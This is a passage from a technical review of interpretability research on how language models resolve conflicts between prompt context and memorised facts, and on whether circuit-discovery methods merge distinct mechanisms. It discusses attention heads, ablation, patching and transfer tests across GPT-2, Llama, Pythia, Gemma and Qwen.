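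The choice of measure may explain part of the disagreement. Wiegman and colleagues used softmax-normalised scores as well as ordinary logits. The normalised scores add up to 1, so if a head lowers the logit for "Google", the score of every other word rises, including "Microsoft", which is copied from the subject. A head that only suppressed one word could then appear to promote another. The heads might also treat true and false statements differently at normal strength. Comparing their separate effects on each logit, with the attention weights unchanged, would test this.

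Wiegman and colleagues also report that strengthening several fact-favouring heads together can improve accuracy by more than the sum of their separate improvements, especially if the copying heads are also suppressed. This could happen even if the heads don't interact, because their effects on the logits can simply add up while accuracy changes only when the top answer does. For example, if "Google" leads the factual answer by 3 logits and strengthening either of two heads reduces that lead by 2, the answer changes only when both are strengthened.

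### Recall, copying and suppression

The iPhone prompt may involve three mechanisms: recalling "Apple" from the subject's representation, copying "Google", and suppressing that copying. The four tests from the first section give clearer results for some pairs of mechanisms than for others.

The strongest copying heads in GPT-2 are different from the strongest suppressing heads. Both attend to the same word, however, so they probably share the earlier components that represent "Google" there. None of these studies calculated edge overlap. They also don't list recall heads in GPT-2 for comparison, partly because the difference between two logits hides some kinds of recall. Chughtai and colleagues found heads and MLP blocks in Pythia that raise the logits of many possible answers at once. If such a component added 3 to the logits of both "Apple" and "Google", it would not change the difference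 between them, yet "Apple" might not be a serious candidate without it.

None of the studies ran a full transfer test, which would require a complete circuit for at least one mechanism, but they did test whether an intervention's effects carry over to other prompts. The suppressing effect of L10H7 and L11H10 carried over from false statements to true ones, which supports treating suppression as a mechanism that works without a conflict. The effect of head 15.7 in Pythia didn't carry over from capitals to other facts. This could mean that recall uses different heads for different subjects, but only if the head takes part in recall.

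Ablation and dependence are more informative about copying and suppression. Copying still works without suppression, since the memorised answer wins even less often when L10H7 and L11H10 are ablated. Suppression probably depends on copying. McDougall and colleagues showed on the indirect object task that the negative heads attend to "Mary" because the name movers have promoted it, and the same name movers promote "Google" here. Nobody in these studies patched the connection on "Redefine" prompts, so this dependence is inferred from another task. A one-way dependence would match the chained model from the first section, where the opposing head lowers the name that the copying head wrote.

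Suppression is separable from recall in the sense that it can operate without supplying a fact. It works against true statements, and strengthening it often produces an unrelated word. There is less evidence that recall survives without suppression. Ablation cut memorised answers from 4.13% to 0.65%, but it also left "Google" with a higher logit, so the fall doesn't show that recall was damaged. A better test would ablate the two heads and record the logit of "Apple" by itself, both on the "Redefine" prompt and on "iPhone was developed by" alone. The heads contribute little directly to the true answer, which suggests that this logit would barely change.

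Most of the opposition that Ortu and colleagues measured in GPT-2 is therefore between copying and its suppression, which is little evidence that recall has a separate circuit. The best evidence would be a demonstration that recall and copying work independently in the same prompt, which these experiments did not test.

Ortu and colleagues looked for signs of recall at the subject. At the subject's position in the second sentence, the first MLP block raised the average logit of the true answer from 0.9 to 1.93. But Dotsinski and colleagues saw strong signals at the subject mainly for cars and computers, where product names tend to include the company. They found no such signal for arts and entertainment, and in Pythia-6.9B the true answer was not strongest at the subject. GPT-2 also uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so the token "Microsoft" would tend to have a high logit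 at its own position before the model had recalled anything about it.

Models can copy random tokens and can recall facts when there is no answer to copy, but this doesn't show that the two mechanisms are independent when both are active. The false statement comes before the second "iPhone", so attention could carry "Google" to that position and change which associations the MLP blocks add. Copying would then weaken recall there, before the two answers are combined at the end of the prompt.

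Patching could test this in both directions. A researcher could replace the representation of the second "iPhone" with the one from a prompt without the false statement, and see whether the logit of "Apple" rises. They could also ablate the early MLP blocks at that position and see whether the model still copies "Google" as strongly. If neither change affected the other mechanism, the two would be parallel computations that combine only in the final logits. The prompts would have to exclude subjects like "Microsoft Office 2007", where copying alone can supply the true answer.

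## Conflicts between prompt and memory in larger models

In GPT-2 small, two heads account for most of the opposition to the prompt's answer, and strengthening them changes many of the model's answers. Dotsinski and colleagues repeated these experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, which has nearly 70 times as many parameters. The prompt and memory still competed, but the heads were much less specialised.

### Weaker specialisation in Llama

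Only one Llama head, L27H20, strongly favoured the prompt's answer, while many heads each contributed a little to the memorised one. Dotsinski and colleagues turned off L27H20 and, in a separate test, multiplied the attention to the prompt's answer from the two heads that most favoured the memorised one. Each intervention raised the share of memorised answers only from 15% to about 22%. In GPT-2, strengthening two heads had raised it from 5% to 46% on prompts selected in the same way.

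The computation may involve more heads in Llama, or the method may miss the important ones. Dotsinski and colleagues relied on logit attribution, which may be less reliable in larger models. About half of each answer's final logit appeared only in the last layer, and they could not explain why.

The intervention had limits in GPT-2 as well. When the prompt began with "Validate" instead of "Redefine", strengthening the heads produced 50% memorised answers, but only 31% with "Review". When the researchers sorted the prompts by topic, the memorised answer won most of the time in only three categories, which were vehicles, computers, and internet and telecoms. Dotsinski and colleagues conclude that the important heads vary with the topic. But in the vehicle and computer prompts, the subject usually contains the true answer, so copying from the subject could produce much of the same pattern even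 if the important heads did not change.

An older experiment suggests that suppression in Llama models is spread out. In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) told Llama 2 chat models to answer truthfully but not to use a certain word, then gave them prompts such as "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of". Forbidding the correct answer reduced its odds by a factor of more than 1,000 on average, compared with forbidding a wrong answer.

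In the 7-billion-parameter model, the final residual stream is the sum of 1,057 outputs: the embedding, 1,024 attention heads and 32 MLP blocks. The researchers took outputs from runs in which the prompt forbade the correct answer and inserted them into runs in which it forbade a wrong one. Inserting the 35 most important outputs, from 28 heads and 7 MLP blocks, suppressed the correct answer as strongly as inserting all 1,057. The 13-billion-parameter model needed 36 outputs, and the 70-billion-parameter model needed 34.

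These components did not all work the same way. The most important head gave 57% of its attention to the forbidden word, while another of the 28 gave it 0.04%. Some also responded to the wrong word. When the instructions forbade "floor" but described the assistant as "from California", the probability of "California" as the answer fell from 96.3% to 17.7%.

*Forbidden Facts* describes the suppressing components as a circuit that interferes with factual recall, which implies two circuits. But the suppressing heads attended more to the forbidden word when it was also the correct answer. Suppression therefore seems to depend partly on recall, much as L10H7 in GPT-2 depends on what earlier components predict. The experiment measured only the 35 components' direct effects on the output and left out the earlier components they rely on, so the 35 are not a complete circuit.

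### Heads that change sides

A head can look unimportant because it favours different answers on different prompts. Campregher and colleagues compared prompts whose answers were locations, languages or organisations. In GPT-2, the most influential heads varied in strength but always favoured the same side. In Pythia-6.9B, heads L18H10 and L24H5 favoured the prompt's answer in some categories and the memorised answer in others. For example, L24H5 favoured the prompt's answer for locations and the memorised answer for languages, and had little effect for organisations.

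A search that ranks heads by their average effect would miss such heads. Suppose that a head adds 0.8 to the lead of the prompt's answer on half of the prompts and subtracts 0.8 on the other half. Its average effect is 0, the same as a head that does nothing, but its standard deviation is 0.8. Across the whole dataset, L18H10 and L24H5 had average effects of 0.00 and 0.03, while the standard deviation for L24H5 was 0.78.

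A head can favour the prompt's answer in some cases and the memorised answer in others without responding to where the answer came from. The weights of L24H5 mostly encode words related to English-speaking Commonwealth countries. If the head simply raised the logit of "English", it would favour that answer whether it was the true one from memory or the false one from the prompt. Its preference would then depend on which words the dataset paired. Campregher and colleagues didn't test this. They suggest that heads become more specialised as models grow, but they compared only two models, from different families.

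### Separate heads for memory and context

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, make the strongest case for two separate groups of heads. They selected questions about capital cities that each model could answer, then put a false statement before each question, as in "The capital of France is Rome. Q: What is the capital of France? A:". They analysed GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, and tested their method on these and six other models with up to 13 billion parameters.

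They first blocked attention from the last position to different parts of the prompt. In GPT-2 XL, the last position received information from the question first. When the model was going to answer "Paris", blocking attention to "Rome" in later layers made "Paris" more likely, while blocking attention to "France" in the false statement made it less likely. The model was evidently retrieving the true capital partly from the false statement.

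Jin and colleagues then selected the 5% of heads most important for each answer. The "memory heads" mostly extracted the memorised answer and the "context heads" mostly extracted the prompt's answer, so they suggested that the two roles were mutually exclusive. To control which answer the model gave, they used path patching to find the heads that worked against the answer they wanted, and set those heads' outputs to zero. Removing about 5% of a model's heads, or 60 in GPT-2 XL, usually worked well.

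| Model | Memorised answers, before and after removing opposing heads | Prompt's answers, before and after removing opposing heads |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 59.2% → 97.9% | 40.8% → 68.9% |
| GPT-J | 37.5% → 93.3% | 62.5% → 99.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 46.3% → 98.1% | 53.7% → 97.4% |
| Average of eight models | 49.7% → 93.7% | 50.3% → 88.8% |

The experiments on GPT-2 small left open whether recall and copying can each work without the other on the same prompt. In Llama 2 7B, removing one set of heads made the model give almost only memorised answers, and removing another made it give almost only answers from the prompt. This is good but not conclusive evidence that the later stages of the two mechanisms are separable. The researchers recorded only which answer the model gave, and a mechanism could be much weaker after the removal and still determine the answer. Both mechanisms could also rely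 on the same early MLP blocks, which the researchers left in place.

Jin and colleagues call these heads universal because the heads they found using facts about capitals also affected other kinds of fact. But the size of the effect varied greatly. In Llama 2 13B, removing the opposing heads raised the share of memorised answers from 1.6% to 71.2% for official languages, but only from 5.6% to 11.9% for continents.

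### Heads that contribute to both

In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) tested whether heads keep their roles when the prompt gives more evidence for the false answer. Their prompts contained no false statement, one false sentence, or a coherent paragraph of invented evidence. They studied six models with up to 8 billion parameters, looking most closely at Gemma-2b, which gave the correct capital in 94% of cases without a conflict, 15% after the false sentence and 1% after the paragraph.

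Removing a whole attention or MLP block nearly always made the correct answer less likely when there was no conflict and more likely after a conflicting paragraph. This is weak evidence that the blocks change roles, because a probability near 1 can hardly rise and one near 0 can hardly fall.

Their results for single heads are more convincing. They found the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the prompt's answer when the prompt contained one false sentence. They then removed the same heads when the prompt contained a paragraph instead. The table shows how each removal changed the probabilities of the two answers.

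| Head removed | Prompt's answer, after a sentence | Memorised answer, after a sentence | Prompt's answer, after a paragraph | Memorised answer, after a paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L8H0 | +0.18 | −0.03 | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| L15H6 | +0.16 | −0.04 | +0.08 | −0.04 |
| L9H3 | +0.13 | −0.08 | −0.17 | +0.09 |
| L13H5 | +0.11 | −0.03 | −0.13 | +0.07 |

After a single sentence, all four heads promote the memorised answer, since removing them makes it less likely. After a paragraph, L9H3 and L13H5 promote the prompt's answer instead. Li and colleagues conclude that influential heads carry information from both memory and the prompt, and that the rest of the input determines which has more effect.

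This doesn't follow from the reversal alone, because L10H7 in GPT-2 suppresses copied words whether they are true or false, so it can oppose either the right or the wrong answer while doing the same thing. Li and colleagues also measured the total effect of removing a head, which includes how later components respond.

When researchers remove several heads, removing an early one changes the input to later ones, which may then have a different effect from the one the researchers measured. After a paragraph, the probability of the memorised answer was 0.03 in the intact model. It rose to 0.12 when Li and colleagues removed the head whose removal helped most, and to 0.24 when they removed the top three. It was only 0.14 when they removed the top ten, although each of those removals had helped by itself.

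To avoid this problem, Li and colleagues run the model twice. They save the outputs of about five heads in an ordinary run, then add scaled copies of these outputs in a second run. They use only heads whose effect is consistent whether or not the prompt conflicts with memory. Across six subjects, this raised Gemma's accuracy after a paragraph from 0.2% to 73.4%. A single-run version reached 52.7%, and Jin and colleagues' method reached 42.4%.

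The findings of the two papers are mostly compatible. Jin and colleagues identified their heads on short false statements about capitals, where a fixed division between memory heads and prompt heads works well. When Li and colleagues tested both methods on Llama 2 7B, average accuracy after a single false sentence was 82.0% for the earlier method and 82.5% for theirs. After a paragraph, the earlier method averaged 54.5% and theirs 83.0%. Li and colleagues' method also depends on finding heads that consistently favor either the prompt or memory, so some heads do have fairly stable roles.

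But some heads in Gemma have both roles. Removing the supposed context heads also reduced the model's accuracy on prompts without a false statement, from 78.1% to 61.2%, so some of these heads must have been helping it to recall facts. The two Llama models in the same comparison lost little or no accuracy, so the overlap may vary between models. Jin and colleagues had warned that the heads they identified might have other functions.

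### Is there a shared deciding component?

Jin and colleagues also gave GPT-2 XL prompts with both a true and a false statement about the same capital. The model gave the true answer 97.6% of the time, but it seemed to copy it from the true statement instead of retrieving it from memory. They took this as evidence that something in the attention blocks selects between sources. If the same component controls both copying and recall, the case for treating them as parts of one circuit is stronger.

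Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, looked for such a component. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to follow an instruction either to use a false statement or to ignore it, then patched attention outputs between prompts that differed only in this instruction. Patching layers 12 to 16 at the last position was enough to switch the answer. The two answers entered the residual stream through different sets of layers, but patching either one worked well only if it included layer 24. They suggest that layers 12 to 16 write a signal that determines which answer layer 24 loads.

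They then searched for a single direction that carries this signal after layer 16. If *h* is the residual stream and *u* is a vector of length 1, they replaced *h* with

*h*′ = *h* − (*u* · *h*)*u* + *cu*

which sets the component along *u* to *c* and leaves everything else unchanged. A value of 6 made the model follow the prompt, and −6 made it follow memory. Without any instruction in the prompt, the model gave the right answer for both settings on 83% of examples, compared with 95% when it received instructions and no intervention. The same direction worked on 73% of examples in the instruction-tuned model before this extra training. Minder and colleagues found similar directions in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B.

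These results show that one direction can control the choice, but not that the model normally uses it when there is no instruction. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, tested this with statements that differed only in how authoritative they sounded. One prompt might say that the grass is "definitely purple", and another might call this an unverified rumour. Qwen2.5-7B followed the false statement 90% of the time with the confident wording and 14% with the rumour wording.

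They found a direction for authority at each layer from prompts in which the statement was true, so the direction could not simply represent a conflict. They then exchanged the values along these directions, at eight layers, between matching pairs of prompts with false statements. If *p*ₕ and *p*ₗ are the rates of following high- and low-authority statements, and *p*ₕ′ and *p*ₗ′ are the rates after the exchange, their measure is

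gap closure = [(*p*ₗ′ − *p*ₗ) + (*p*ₕ − *p*ₕ′)] / (*p*ₕ − *p*ₗ)

The exchange closed 68% of the gap in Qwen, 56% in Llama 3.1 8B and 30% in OLMo-2-7B, while exchanging values along random directions had almost no effect. A score of 100% means authority no longer makes a difference, and a complete reversal would score 200%, so even in Qwen the average prompt moved only about a third of the way to its partner's behaviour. These directions contribute to the choice, but much of it happens outside them.

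The directions also transferred poorly between tasks. On questions about what objects are made of, directions learned from colours closed 9% of the gap, compared with 57% for directions learned from materials. On questions about colours, directions learned from materials closed 21%, compared with 74% for directions learned from colours. A direction learned from facts about US states could distinguish high from low authority almost perfectly on facts about countries, and vice versa, but exchanging values along it at any single layer changed the model's choices by less than 4 percentage points. Shih and colleagues note that a shared representation could still exist in a form that a single direction doesn't capture.

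This counts against one universal switch, but it doesn't contradict Minder and colleagues, whose direction worked on several datasets. They trained it to represent an explicit instruction, while Shih and colleagues studied how believable a statement sounds. A model could represent the two separately, and both could influence its answer.

Other recent work also suggests that a single deciding component is unnecessary in some cases. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that when both sources were active, Llama followed the prompt in 85% of cases for the facts it was least certain of and in 54% for those it was most certain of. This pattern would arise if each source simply added to the logit of its own answer, because a more certain fact would start with a higher logit. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, studied conflicts between two memorised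 facts in four models. They found no attention heads that resolve such conflicts in general, and suggest that separate circuits may encode the competing facts.

Instruction tuning seems to adjust this competition without creating a new mechanism for resolving it. According to *Rewired or Gated?* (2026), base models and their instruction-tuned versions use the same heads in the same roles, including heads that serve both prompt and memory, and tuning changes only how strongly each head contributes. The tuned models were more likely to reject a brief false statement, even though one might expect them to follow the user's prompt more closely.

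### Counting circuits when mechanisms share a head

Li and colleagues prove that a single head can contain both mechanisms. They construct a transformer with two layers and one head in each. The first is a previous-token head. The second head gives a score of *C*₁ to the token it should copy and *C*₂ to the subject of a memorised fact. Its OV circuit copies the token with strength *C*₃ and turns the subject into the memorised answer with strength *C*₄. When a prompt contains both, the logits are

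copied answer: *C*₃ exp(*C*₁)/*Z*

memorised answer: *C*₄ exp(*C*₂)/*Z*

where *Z* is the sum of exp(score) over all positions. The model gives whichever answer has the higher logit.

Suppose that *C*₁ is 2, *C*₂ is 1, *C*₃ and *C*₄ are both 10, and ten other positions have a score of 0. The copied answer's logit is then about 3.7 and the memorised answer's is 1.4. Without the first head, the second can't identify the token to copy, so *C*₁ falls to 0. The copied answer's logit drops to 0.7 and the memorised answer's rises to 2.0, so the second head now raises the memorised answer more than the copied one. This happens because copying no longer takes up attention that recall could use, not because the memorised answer was being suppressed before.

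Listing the heads gives a misleading count of circuits here. Copying needs both heads and recall needs only the second, so recall looks like part of the copying circuit. It looks the same when the circuits are compared by edges between whole heads. Copying uses four edges (from the embedding to each head, from the first head to the second, and from the second head to the output), and recall uses two of them, for an overlap of 0.5. The copying circuit would pass a transfer test on recall prompts, because it contains everything that recall needs. Yet setting *C*₄ to 0 would remove recall and leave copying intact. On the narrow reading there are two circuits, but no ablation of whole heads can remove recall alone.

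The number of heads is a poor guide to the number of circuits, because two mechanisms can share a head and one mechanism can use dozens, as suppression does in Llama 2. To separate mechanisms within a head, researchers would have to divide the head's output by the positions it attends to, or into learned features, and then remove one part at a time.

It isn't yet clear how often real heads work like the one in this construction. Li and colleagues also prove that ordinary training can produce such a head, but only in a simplified model where the first layer has already learned its role. Nobody has divided the output of L9H3 or L13H5 in Gemma this way, so each could contain two mechanisms or one whose effect depends on the prompt.

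## One circuit found on a mixture of tasks

In the transformer that Li and colleagues constructed, copying and recall were part of one circuit because they shared a head. Two mechanisms can also end up in one circuit because of how researchers search for it. Rai and colleagues ran standard discovery methods on prompts from two tasks at once and usually found a single circuit that worked on both.

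### Why averaging always gives one circuit

Most automated methods give every edge a score on every prompt, average each edge's scores over the dataset, and keep the top-ranked edges. They don't check whether the model handles all the prompts the same way, so they produce one list of edges even if the model uses one mechanism for half of the prompts and another for the rest.

Suppose that a model can add numbers and can also keep track of which object is in which box, and that researchers keep only two edges. These scores are invented:

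| Edge | Average score on addition | Average score on boxes | Average score on an equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The circuit found on addition alone consists of edges 1 and 3, and the one found on boxes alone consists of edges 2 and 3. The circuit found on the mixture consists of edges 1 and 2, the most important edge for each task. If addition made up only a tenth of the prompts, edge 1 would average 0.08 and edge 3 would replace it. A mechanism that few prompts use can therefore be left out of the circuit.

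### Addition mixed with entity binding

Rai and colleagues studied four tasks: the indirect object task, addition, completing a repeated sequence of names, and entity binding, which means keeping track of which items belong together. A binding prompt might be "The ring is in box B, the map is in box K. Box B contains the". They found circuits with EAP-IG, the method that averages gradients over several steps, and kept 5% of the edges. These are the faithfulness scores in Llama 3.1 8B for addition and binding:

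| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each task's own circuit performs poorly on the other task, and the addition circuit does worse on binding than the ablated baseline. But the mixed circuit matches the addition circuit on addition and beats the binding circuit on binding. A researcher who saw only the mixed circuit and its scores would have no reason to suspect that it covered two tasks.

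The mixed circuit appears to combine parts of the two single-task circuits. Of its edges, 28% are in both, 15% are only in the addition circuit, 55% are only in the binding circuit, and 2% are in neither. All three circuits have the same number of edges, so the mixed circuit contains only 43% of the addition circuit's edges, yet it is just as faithful to addition. More than half of the addition circuit's edges can evidently be replaced without lowering faithfulness, so an edge's presence in a circuit is weak evidence that the mechanism needs it.

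The other mixtures gave similar results with EAP-IG. Across ten combinations of model and task pair, the mixed circuit never scored below 0.46 on either task. An unequal mixture also worked in GPT-2 small. Indirect object prompts made up only 30% of a mixture with sequence completion, and the mixed circuit still reached 88% of the faithfulness of a circuit found on indirect object prompts alone.

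Plain EAP, which uses a single gradient, sometimes behaved differently. On the same mixture of addition and binding, its circuit scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on binding, so it mostly captured addition. Rai and colleagues therefore claim only that discovery methods can combine mechanisms without the faithfulness score revealing it.

### Variants of a single task

Researchers wouldn't normally look for one circuit for both addition and boxes, but a single task may also contain several mechanisms, which is a more practical concern. To test this, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of their four tasks, changing the wording, the length or the kind of names. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on other variants that differed in only one respect.

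They counted a transfer as a failure if the circuit scored lower than the target variant's own circuit by more than chance variation would explain. They estimated this variation by repeatedly resampling the 200 test prompts.

| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
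| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All 136 pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding supplies 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly describe that task.

The seven pairs in the last column are the best evidence of different mechanisms. In three of them, one from each model, both variants were indirect object sentences, one with ordinary names and the other with labels such as "Person X". In GPT-2 small, the circuit for names scored 0.56 on labels, compared with 0.83 for the labels' own circuit. The circuit for labels scored 0.60 on names, compared with 0.73 for the names' own circuit. Each circuit does worse on the other variant but still reproduces more than half of the model's preference there, so the two variants probably share much of their computation, unlike addition and binding.

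One-way transfer is harder to interpret because one mechanism may include the other. In Llama, the circuit for indirect object sentences with three people scored 0.98 on sentences with two, but the circuit for two people scored only 0.57 on sentences with three. Choosing among three names may well require everything that choosing between two does, and more.

Two mechanisms that partly overlap can produce one-way transfer even if neither includes the other. Suppose that one uses edges 1, 2 and 3, and the other uses edges 2, 3 and 4. If the first still works without edge 1 but the second fails without edge 4, only the second circuit will transfer to the other task.

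One-way transfer can also occur because one of the circuits is poor. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for binding prompts with three boxes scored 0.41 on its own test prompts. The circuits for the six other list lengths scored 0.82 to 1.55 on those prompts, but the three-box circuit fell well short on the prompts for all six other lengths. This circuit therefore accounts for six of the 86 one-way pairs, and it is weak evidence of how Qwen handles lists of three.

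The criterion also counts overshooting as success, because it penalises only shortfalls. Qwen's circuit for eight boxes scored 1.98 on prompts with two, meaning it favoured the right answer about twice as strongly as the full model did, and this counts as a transfer. It would fail badly on the measure Mueller and colleagues call CMD, which penalises any distance from the model. Under that measure, some of the pairs that transfer in one direction might not transfer in either.

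### Grouping the prompts first

Rai and colleagues propose sorting the prompts into groups before searching for circuits, so that averaging takes place only within a group. Their version of this works as follows:

1. Score every edge on each prompt separately.
2. For each prompt, list the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score.
3. Compress these lists to 20 numbers per prompt, and use a clustering algorithm to group prompts with similar numbers.
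4. Find a circuit for each group with an existing method.

In all three models, the algorithm separated mixtures of whole tasks into groups that each contained prompts from a single task, although it never saw the task labels. Each group's circuit was faithful to its own task and scored near zero on most prompts from the other tasks. When the researchers split the prompts at random, every circuit worked on all the tasks.

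The results were weaker within tasks. For the seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred, the algorithm put 87–100% of prompts in a group dominated by their own variant, compared with 50% for random groups. But the groups' circuits specialised clearly in only four of these pairs, and random groups showed a similar division in two pairs. For the other 129 pairs, the algorithm's groups were not consistently clearer than random ones.

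The number of groups is also a poor estimate of the number of mechanisms. In GPT-2 small, an automatic rule chose seven groups for a mixture of two tasks. Within single tasks, the rule created so many groups that the researchers set the number by hand to match the number of variants. The algorithm can separate prompts that differ only in wording. In Llama, it put addition questions beginning "How much is" in their own group, even though the circuit for each of three phrasings scored between 0.96 and 1.03 on the other two phrasings' prompts.

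Rai and colleagues treat the groups as hypotheses to test, which seems right. The method is more useful as a warning that a dataset is mixed than as a way to count the mechanisms it contains.

### Two families of circuits for choosing a name

Another way to avoid averaging is to find a separate circuit for each prompt and see which are similar. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) did this for the indirect object task in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*.

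Their method explains why a head attends where it does. The matrix *QᵀK* in a head's QK circuit can be split into pairs of directions *uₖ* and *vₖ*, each pair with a strength *σₖ*. The score for attending from position *i* to position *j* is then

score(*i*, *j*) = Σₖ *σₖ* (*uₖ* · *xᵢ*)(*vₖ* · *xⱼ*)

Since *xᵢ* and *xⱼ* are sums of earlier components' outputs, the score breaks down into many small contributions, which Franco and colleagues call signals. Each signal comes from one component writing along one direction. They remove the most influential signals until the head no longer attends to the token, and the removed signals become edges of the circuit. They then repeat this for the earlier heads that sent those signals.

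In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clear families that depended on the order of the names, one for sentences like "Mary and John … John" and the other for sentences like "John and Mary … John". The rest of the wording made little difference. In Pythia-160M, the circuits formed many smaller families that depended on the wording instead.

The two families in GPT-2 share many heads and signals, including the name mover L9H9, but direct this head differently. When the right name comes second, four heads mark it with a signal that an automatic labelling system described as "second item in a parallel pair", and L9H9 uses that signal to find the name. When the right name comes first, that signal can't identify it, so L9H9 relies on more general cues about repetition and sentence structure.

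This may explain why Miller and colleagues found that the published circuit matched GPT-2 better for one name order than for the other. It also fits Rai and colleagues' transfer results for the same two orders in GPT-2. The circuit for "John and Mary … John" scored 0.55 on the other order, close to the 0.59 scored by that order's own circuit. The other order's circuit scored only 0.52 on "John and Mary … John", compared with 0.85 for the circuit found on that order. A circuit can thus transfer in only one direction between prompts that use the same final head but identify the name differently.

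The descriptions of the signals are the least reliable part of this account. A language model wrote them, and when they were tested on new text, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 and 31% of those in Gemma-2 2B passed a statistical test. The method also doesn't trace what causes an MLP block to send a signal. But the division into families doesn't depend on the descriptions, because Franco and colleagues compared the edges and directions themselves.

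They also found that a multilingual model used the same components for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese versions of the task, but that some of the signals between those components were specific to one language. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Nainani and colleagues in which the model reused the indirect object circuit on altered prompts but added input edges to it. A list of the heads would not show any of these differences.

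### Three ways to retrieve a bound entity

Prompts can be sorted into groups by mechanism only if a model uses different mechanisms on different prompts. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) describe a task in which models use three mechanisms on the same prompt.

A model given the prompt "Eva loves figs, Max loves rice, Leo loves soup, Ida loves cake. What does Ida love?" could find the answer by position, since Ida is in the fourth pair. Or it could use what Gur-Arieh and colleagues call a lexical mechanism, which finds the item paired with the name "Ida". Or it could use a reflexive mechanism, in which an earlier step produces a pointer to "cake" itself.

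All three mechanisms give "cake", so the ordinary output can't distinguish them. The researchers therefore patched in the last-token residual stream from a second prompt, which they designed so that each mechanism would lead to a different answer. For example, the second prompt might be "Max loves figs, Eva loves soup, Leo loves rice, Ida loves cake. What does Eva love?"

| Mechanism | What the patch carries over | Answer in the first prompt |
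|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second pair | "rice" |
| Lexical | The name "Eva" | "figs" |
| Reflexive | A pointer to "soup" | "soup" |

With 20 pairs in the prompt, Gemma-2 2B relied mainly on position for the first and last pairs. For pairs in the middle, position accounted for only about 20% of its answers, and many others came from neighbouring pairs. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms mattered more there. The lexical mechanism was strongest when the answer came at the end of its group, and the reflexive mechanism was strongest when it came at the start.

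In the reflexive experiment, the patch might have carried the word "soup" itself rather than a pointer to it. To check, the researchers repeated the experiment with an answer that didn't appear in the first prompt. The model didn't give that answer when they patched the same layer, but it did when they patched the next one. The earlier layer therefore seems to hold a pointer that is useless without the word it points to.

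Gur-Arieh and colleagues then tried to predict the model's answers by adding up the three mechanisms. If they point to pairs *p*, *l* and *r*, the predicted logit for the item in pair *i* is

logit(*i*) = *w*ₚ *N*(*i*; *p*, *σ*²) + *w*ₗ [*i* = *l*] + *w*ᵣ [*i* = *r*]

where *N* is a bell curve centred on *p*, and each square bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The weights for the lexical and reflexive terms vary with position, and the bell curve is wider in the middle of the list. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the predictions scored 0.95. A version with only an exact position scored 0.44, slightly worse than giving every item the same probability.

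The mechanisms also affect each other. When the lexical and positional mechanisms point to pairs near each other, the lexical contribution grows and the positional contribution shrinks. A nearby reflexive pointer weakens the lexical contribution. But the formula predicts the answers well without a term for these interactions, so the three mechanisms mostly behave like separate additions to the logits, similar to the parallel model from the first section. This doesn't show that separate heads carry the mechanisms, because the patch replaced the whole residual stream at one position.

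These results may explain some of the transfer failures between binding prompts. In Qwen, the circuits for the third and fourth of eight boxes failed to transfer to the eighth and vice versa, which we would expect if the middle of the list needs a different mix of mechanisms from the end. But in Llama the failure was between the first and eighth boxes, and position should dominate for both, so the mix of mechanisms can't be the whole explanation.

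### Two tasks with most of their heads in common

In the examples so far, one circuit has turned out to contain several mechanisms. Researchers have also described two tasks separately and then found much the same mechanism in both. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares the indirect object task with a task about coloured objects in GPT-2 Medium. A typical prompt in the second task lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then asks for the colour of the pencil.

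Path patching identified the most important heads for each task. Of the 32 heads in either circuit, 25 (78%) were in both. Both circuits start with heads that detect a repeated word and end with mover heads, also called name movers. The main difference is in the middle, where the colour-task circuit has three other heads in place of the S-inhibition heads. These three direct the mover heads towards the right answer instead of away from a wrong one.

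GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three colours, but it chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. Merullo and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads were active in this task but attended to all the colours, so they didn't help exclude the wrong ones. A negative name mover head was nearly inactive. In the indirect object task, this head lowered the logit of the repeated name, whereas the negative name movers in GPT-2 small lower the logit of the correct name.

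When the researchers forced these four heads to divide their attention between the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%. Intervening on only the three S-inhibition heads raised it to 81.5%, and on only the negative head to 78.1%.

The accuracy is not very surprising, because the researchers used the right answer to decide where the heads should attend. A head that lowers the probability of whatever it attends to will help when it is made to attend to the wrong answers. The effect of the S-inhibition heads is more informative. When they attended to the wrong colours, the mover heads attended to those colours less, as expected from the indirect object circuit. The connection between the two groups of heads therefore works in both tasks, even though the model doesn't use it properly in one of them.

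This is better evidence of a shared mechanism than the 78%, because Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that they have no exact way to measure overlap. Still, overlap isn't inevitable. They point out that a number-comparison circuit other researchers had found in GPT-2 small shares essentially no heads with the indirect object circuit.

### Consistency and specificity

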